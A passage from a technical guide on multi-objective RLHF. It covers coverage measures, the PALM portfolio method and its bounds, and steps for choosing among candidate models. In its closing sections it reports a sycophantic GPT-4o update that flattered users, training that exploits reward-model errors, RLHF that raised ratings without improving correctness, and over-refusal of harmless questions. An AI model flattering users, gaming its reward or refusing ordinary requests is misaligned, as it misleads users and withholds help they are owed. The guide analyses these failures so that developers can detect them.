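| Bone Soups | 1.47 | 0.65 | −0.18 | 2.26 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 1.32 | 0.33 | −0.24 | 1.32 |
| Panacea | 0.79 | 0.67 | −0.62 | 3.14 |
| MAESTRO | 1.48 | 0.60 | −0.28 | 2.15 |

A different method scores best on each measure. Rewards-in-Context covers 43 percent more area than Rewarded Soups, but its average score at the requested weights is no higher. Panacea has the smallest area and the highest average. Its worst score is also the lowest, so the high average comes from very high scores at some weights. The gap is the least informative measure because, as Lee and colleagues point out, a model whose outputs don't change with the weights can also have a small gap.

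*On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Bonin, Strickland and Durand, 2026) uses two further measures in simulated robot control. The first counts how many distinct trade-offs a family offers, by finding the share of weight vectors for which each model is best and taking the exponential of the entropy of those shares. In the four-response example, the shares are 45, 12 and 43 percent, which makes about 2.7 effective models. The second, abandoned preference mass, is the share of weight vectors at which a family scores less than 90 percent of a baseline. It tracked the damage from a faulty training technique much better than the count did (its correlation with the change in performance was −0.73, against 0.40 for the count), because a family can offer many distinct trade-offs that are all bad. Part of this advantage is automatic,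 since abandoned mass and performance are calculated from the same weighted scores. The 90 percent threshold also requires a reward with a meaningful zero, which Bradley-Terry rewards lack.

*Beyond Compromise* (2026) uses the cosine between a model's rewards and the weights to measure how closely their proportions match. The cosine ignores the size of the rewards, so a worse model can score higher. With weights of (0.8, 0.2), a model with rewards of (0.4, 0.1) gets the maximum score of 1, while a model with rewards of (0.8, 0.5) gets 0.95 despite being far better on both.

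A weighted score doesn't show whether a model meets a floor, so a company with a harmlessness floor has to check each model's harmlessness level directly. In the example, the first two models have the same weighted reward when the helpfulness weight is about 0.55, but their harmlessness levels are 0.36 and 0.59.

### Why evenly spaced weights make a poor shortlist

A company that can't state its weights needs a few finished models to compare. Developers usually produce these models using evenly spaced weights, but the models may be nearly identical. Hayes and colleagues trained 30 reservoir controllers with randomly drawn weights, and most produced almost the same levels of flooding and water supply.

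Kim and colleagues found the same problem in a language model. They combined the predictions of two Alpaca-7B specialists, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and asked whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the answer was that it depends on one's perspective. With all the weight on safety, it was that it isn't wrong, followed by ethical considerations. Equal weights gave nearly the same answer as the safety specialist, plus a few garbled tokens. Weights of (0.70, 0.30) gave a clearly different answer, that people generally consider it wrong.

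This is only one prompt, but it shows why someone has to read the responses. The answer at (0.70, 0.30) isn't a compromise between the two specialists' answers. Few people would have predicted that the safety specialist would produce the answer approving of killing rabbits for fun.

### Why one model can serve nearby weights

Kim and colleagues' method, PALM (Portfolio of Aligned LLMs, unrelated to Google's PaLM models), chooses weights based on the trained models' performance. The goal is a small set of models that includes a nearly optimal one for every weight vector w, meaning one that scores at least (1 − ε) times the best possible score for w, minus δ. The developer chooses the tolerances ε and δ, and the score can include a KL penalty.

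A fixed model's score is w·L minus a fixed penalty, so a small change in the weights changes the score only slightly. Suppose that moving from weights w to weights v changes no model's score by more than ξ. The best model at w then loses at most ξ, and every other model gains at most ξ, so at v its score is at most 2ξ below the best score.

In the four-response example with β at 0.25, the equal-weight policy scores 0.562 at weights of (0.6, 0.4), where the optimum is 0.570. At (0.8, 0.2) it scores 0.573, and the optimum is 0.639. The loss grows roughly with the square of the distance from equal weights, rising from 0.008 to 0.066 as that distance triples. The general argument gives a much looser bound on the loss, 0.30 for the move to (0.6, 0.4). A grid fine enough to satisfy the proof is therefore much finer than a developer needs, and PALM's later steps avoid training models at most of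 its points.

### The grid, the search and the pruning

PALM first lists candidate weight vectors on a hybrid grid, which uses steps proportional to the weight down to a small value α and then a single step to zero. An even grid with steps of 0.1 would represent (0.95, 0.05) by (0.9, 0.1), which doubles the smaller weight. Proportional steps avoid this, but continuing them toward zero would need ever more points.

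For the mathematics task RLVR-GSM, which has two rewards, Kim and colleagues set α to 0.2 and made each later value 40 percent larger than the last, up to a maximum of 1. Including 0, the values are 0, 0.2, 0.28, 0.39, 0.55, 0.77 and 1. The algorithm gives one reward a weight of 1 and the other each of these values in turn, then rescales each pair to sum to 1. The first reward's weight becomes 1, 0.83, 0.78, 0.72, 0.65, 0.57 or 0.5. Swapping the rewards brings the total to 13 weight vectors.

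The search then trains models only where it has to. For every grid point it keeps the best score that any trained model achieves there and a ceiling that no model can exceed. If the best score is close enough to the ceiling, the point needs no model of its own. Otherwise the search trains a model at the point with the largest shortfall and updates all the scores and ceilings. There are three ways to compute a ceiling, and the search uses the lowest:

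1. Take the best score at another weight vector, and add the largest difference between the two vectors in any one weight, multiplied by R. Here R is the highest total that any model's reward levels can reach, ignoring signs.
2. Average the best scores at trained weight vectors on either side, which works because the optimal value is convex.
3. Reverse the argument about nearby weights, so that the score of a model trained nearby limits how good the best model can be.

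Suppose the developer has trained the two outer models in the four-response example and accepts a 10 percent loss. At equal weights, the better of the two scores only 79 percent of the ceiling calculated earlier (0.497 against 0.627), so the developer trains a third model. The best of the three then scores at least 93 percent of the ceiling at every weight vector between those of the outer two, so the developer needs no more models in that range.

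Pruning removes redundant models from the set. The algorithm keeps the model that covers the most grid points, then the one that covers the most remaining points, and so on until the kept models cover every point. This requires no further training, so a developer can try several tolerances and see how many models each requires.

### What the size bound guarantees

For d rewards and a tolerance μ, Kim and colleagues prove that the final set contains at most

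d × (2 + (6/μ) × log(1/α))^(d − 1)

models, and that the loss at any weight vector is at most 2μ of the best score, plus 3dαR, plus 2μ times the largest possible penalty. The bound shows how the set grows as the tolerances tighten, and that the number of rewards matters most because it appears in the exponent. If each user cares about only a few of the available rewards, a version of PALM for sparse weights replaces most of that exponential growth with a polynomial.

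The theorem's guarantee is weak in practice. HelpSteer, the largest test, used four rewards, an α of 0.09 and proportional steps of 20 percent. Those settings give a bound of about 71,000 models, and the proof allows a loss of at least 40 percent of the best score plus 0.72R. The best score can't exceed R, so the theorem guarantees nothing here. Kim and colleagues acknowledge tuning the tolerances without enforcing all the theorem's conditions.

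The proof also requires every reward level to be non-negative, which the theorem doesn't state. Suppose two models have levels of (10, −10.5) and (0, 0), with no penalty. The first is best at weights of (0.55, 0.45), where it scores 0.775, but at equal weights it scores −0.25, which is worse than the theorem's supporting lemma allows. The standardised HelpSteer rewards can be negative, but a developer can fix this by adding a constant to each reward. This doesn't change which models are best, but it increases R, which loosens the guarantee.

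### PALM's results

The case for PALM therefore rests on its experiments. The table shows the largest set of models for each task. The last two columns give the worst loss at any test weight, as a share of the best score, for PALM and for the same number of models at evenly spaced weights.

| Task | Rewards | Grid | Models tried | Models kept | PALM | Even spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR-GSM | 2 | 13 | 6–13 | 3 | 2.3% | 4.5% |
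| Safety Alignment | 2 | 25 | 8 | 4 | 0.04% | 1.0% |
| Helpful Assistants | 3 | 61 | 14 | 6 | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| HelpSteer | 4 | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 | 6.8% | 14.6% |

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for the first and last tasks. For the other two, they combined specialist models' predictions with MOD, so they could try another weight vector without more training.

On HelpSteer, PALM avoided 99.92 percent of the runs that a full grid would need, but that grid has 14,911 models, too many to train in practice. On RLVR-GSM it avoided only 20 percent, largely because the search that produced the three-model set allowed no loss. With a tolerance of 5 percent plus 0.01, the search stopped after three runs.

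The even-spacing baseline kept every model it trained, which was five on HelpSteer, while PALM trained 11 or 12 and kept the best five. A fairer test applied the same search and pruning to an evenly spaced grid, using 10 to 12 runs. That grid's worst loss with five models was 9.8 percent, so the search and pruning account for more of PALM's advantage than the hybrid grid does.

With three or more rewards, the baseline was also partly random. On Helpful Assistants, its worst loss rose from 4.5 percent with four models to 13.7 percent with five, probably because the random selection left out an important corner.

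PALM's advantage on HelpSteer held across three training seeds, and its losses with five models were between 5.5 and 8.0 percent. However, the researchers chose the models and measured their losses on the same 100 prompts, so losses on new prompts may be higher. The percentages also depend on where each reward's zero lies. The absolute loss does not, and it was 0.065 for PALM and 0.128 for even spacing. With three models, random weights had a smaller absolute loss than PALM (0.138 against 0.171).

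PALM is most useful when a company can't state its weights and can do about twice as many training runs as the number of finished models it wants. A company that has calculated weights from target levels, as in MAP, doesn't need a shortlist.

### From a shortlist to one model

The following steps suit a shortlist of three to six models, whether it comes from PALM or from another method.

1. Remove any model that another model dominates by more than the measurement error, and any that clearly misses a floor.
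2. Read the models' responses to the same prompts side by side. Include ordinary questions, clearly dangerous ones, and harmless ones that sound dangerous.
3. Estimate each model's KL divergence from the reference model, by averaging log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over its own responses, and compare models at similar values.
4. Score the responses with reward models that played no part in training. The collapse of Rewards-in-Context under new reward models shows how much this can change a ranking.
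5. Ask people to compare the remaining models without knowing which is which, and to judge each quality separately.
6. Check every floor on new prompts.
7. Record the choice, the test results, the models rejected and the reasons.

The third step keeps a model from looking better only because of a weaker KL penalty. At equal weights in the four-response example, a β of 0.25 gives reward levels of (0.64, 0.59) and a β of 0.1 gives (0.76, 0.67). The second model scores higher on both rewards, but its KL divergence is 0.86, compared with 0.24 for the first. Training another version of the first model with a smaller β shows whether one method is better or its higher rewards come only from a weaker penalty.

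The sixth step needs new prompts because choosing the best of several noisy results favours models that scored well by chance. If five models are equally good and each measurement has a standard error of 0.05, the apparent winner will look about 0.06 better than it is. Hayes and colleagues recommend a separate, thorough evaluation before selecting any policy, because estimates from training can be noisy or biased.

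Comparing models also requires large enough samples. If people prefer one model 55 percent of the time, 100 comparisons can't reliably distinguish this from a tie; it takes about 400. If none of 300 responses is unsafe, the true rate of unsafe responses could still be as high as 1 percent.

A shortlist may not include a good match for a given harmlessness floor. Two of the three models in the example keep harmlessness above 0.475, but the more helpful one scores only 0.64 on helpfulness, while the weights calculated earlier for that floor give 0.82. In that case, the company should use the shortlist to agree on the floor, then train one more model at the calculated weights.

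### When the tests look good and the testers disagree

An update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, shows how this process can fail even with people involved. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that OpenAI released the update on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

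Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and launched the model anyway. Its user trials relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal the new reward used, so they were unlikely to reveal a flaw in that reward.

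OpenAI has since said that it will treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative, and will give more weight to hands-on testing. The case also shows that adding a reward reduces the existing rewards' share of the total weight. If a developer adds a reward with a weight of 0.5 to a primary reward with a weight of 1, the primary reward's share falls to two thirds, although its weight is unchanged. After adding a reward, the developer should therefore retest the qualities that the older rewards protect.

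### Warning signs

| Sign | Likely causes | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Different weights give nearly the same model | The rewards hardly conflict, one barely varies, or the model ignores its weights | Train a specialist at each end. If the two differ, fix the method that produces the models in between. If not, offer fewer settings |
| A small change in weights gives a very different model | β is too small, or a training run went wrong | Repeat the run with another seed, then try a larger β or intermediate weights |
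| Harmlessness improves along with the refusal rate | The reward model scores refusals highly whatever the question | Count refusals of harmless questions and retrain the reward model |
| Rewards rise but judges see no improvement | Training is exploiting errors in the reward model | Compare earlier checkpoints, raise β or replace the reward model |

Lee and colleagues got nearly identical summaries from one pair of rewards, which is an example of the first problem. Even separately trained models differed only slightly, so MAESTRO's conditioning wasn't the main cause. They note that the two rewards ranked pairs of responses the same way 44 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected by chance, compared with 26 percent for harmlessness and helpfulness. But independence alone doesn't explain why a front shrinks to a point. If two independent rewards are normally distributed with equal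 spread, the optimal policy's gain on each is proportional to its weight, so models trained with different weights should still differ. The developer should also check whether one reward barely varies within prompts and whether the KL penalty is too strong.

*The Policy Cliff* (2025) argues that sudden jumps can occur because a small error in the reward can move the best policy discontinuously. With a KL penalty, the exact optimum changes smoothly with the weights, though a small β can make the change very steep. Changes in the training data can also cause jumps. In the paper's experiments with several rewards, removing one dataset caused large shifts in performance on different tests. Models on a shortlist should therefore be trained on the same data, or the developer can't tell whether the weights caused a difference.

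Refusals can make a bad model look like a legitimate trade-off. On HH-RLHF, the models that put most of the weight on harmlessness seemed to have traded helpfulness for safety. When Lee and colleagues rescored them with new reward models, this half of every method's front got worse on both qualities, partly because the models refused questions such as the one about yogurt. The problem didn't appear on BeaverTails, where the prompts are harmful and refusing is often right, so a test set of only dangerous prompts would miss it.

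Judges can also see improvements that aren't there. *The Policy Cliff* cites experiments in which RLHF made people rate a model's answers much higher while the answers' correctness stagnated or fell. For questions with a right answer, the company should check the model's answers against a key or give judges the time and sources to verify them.
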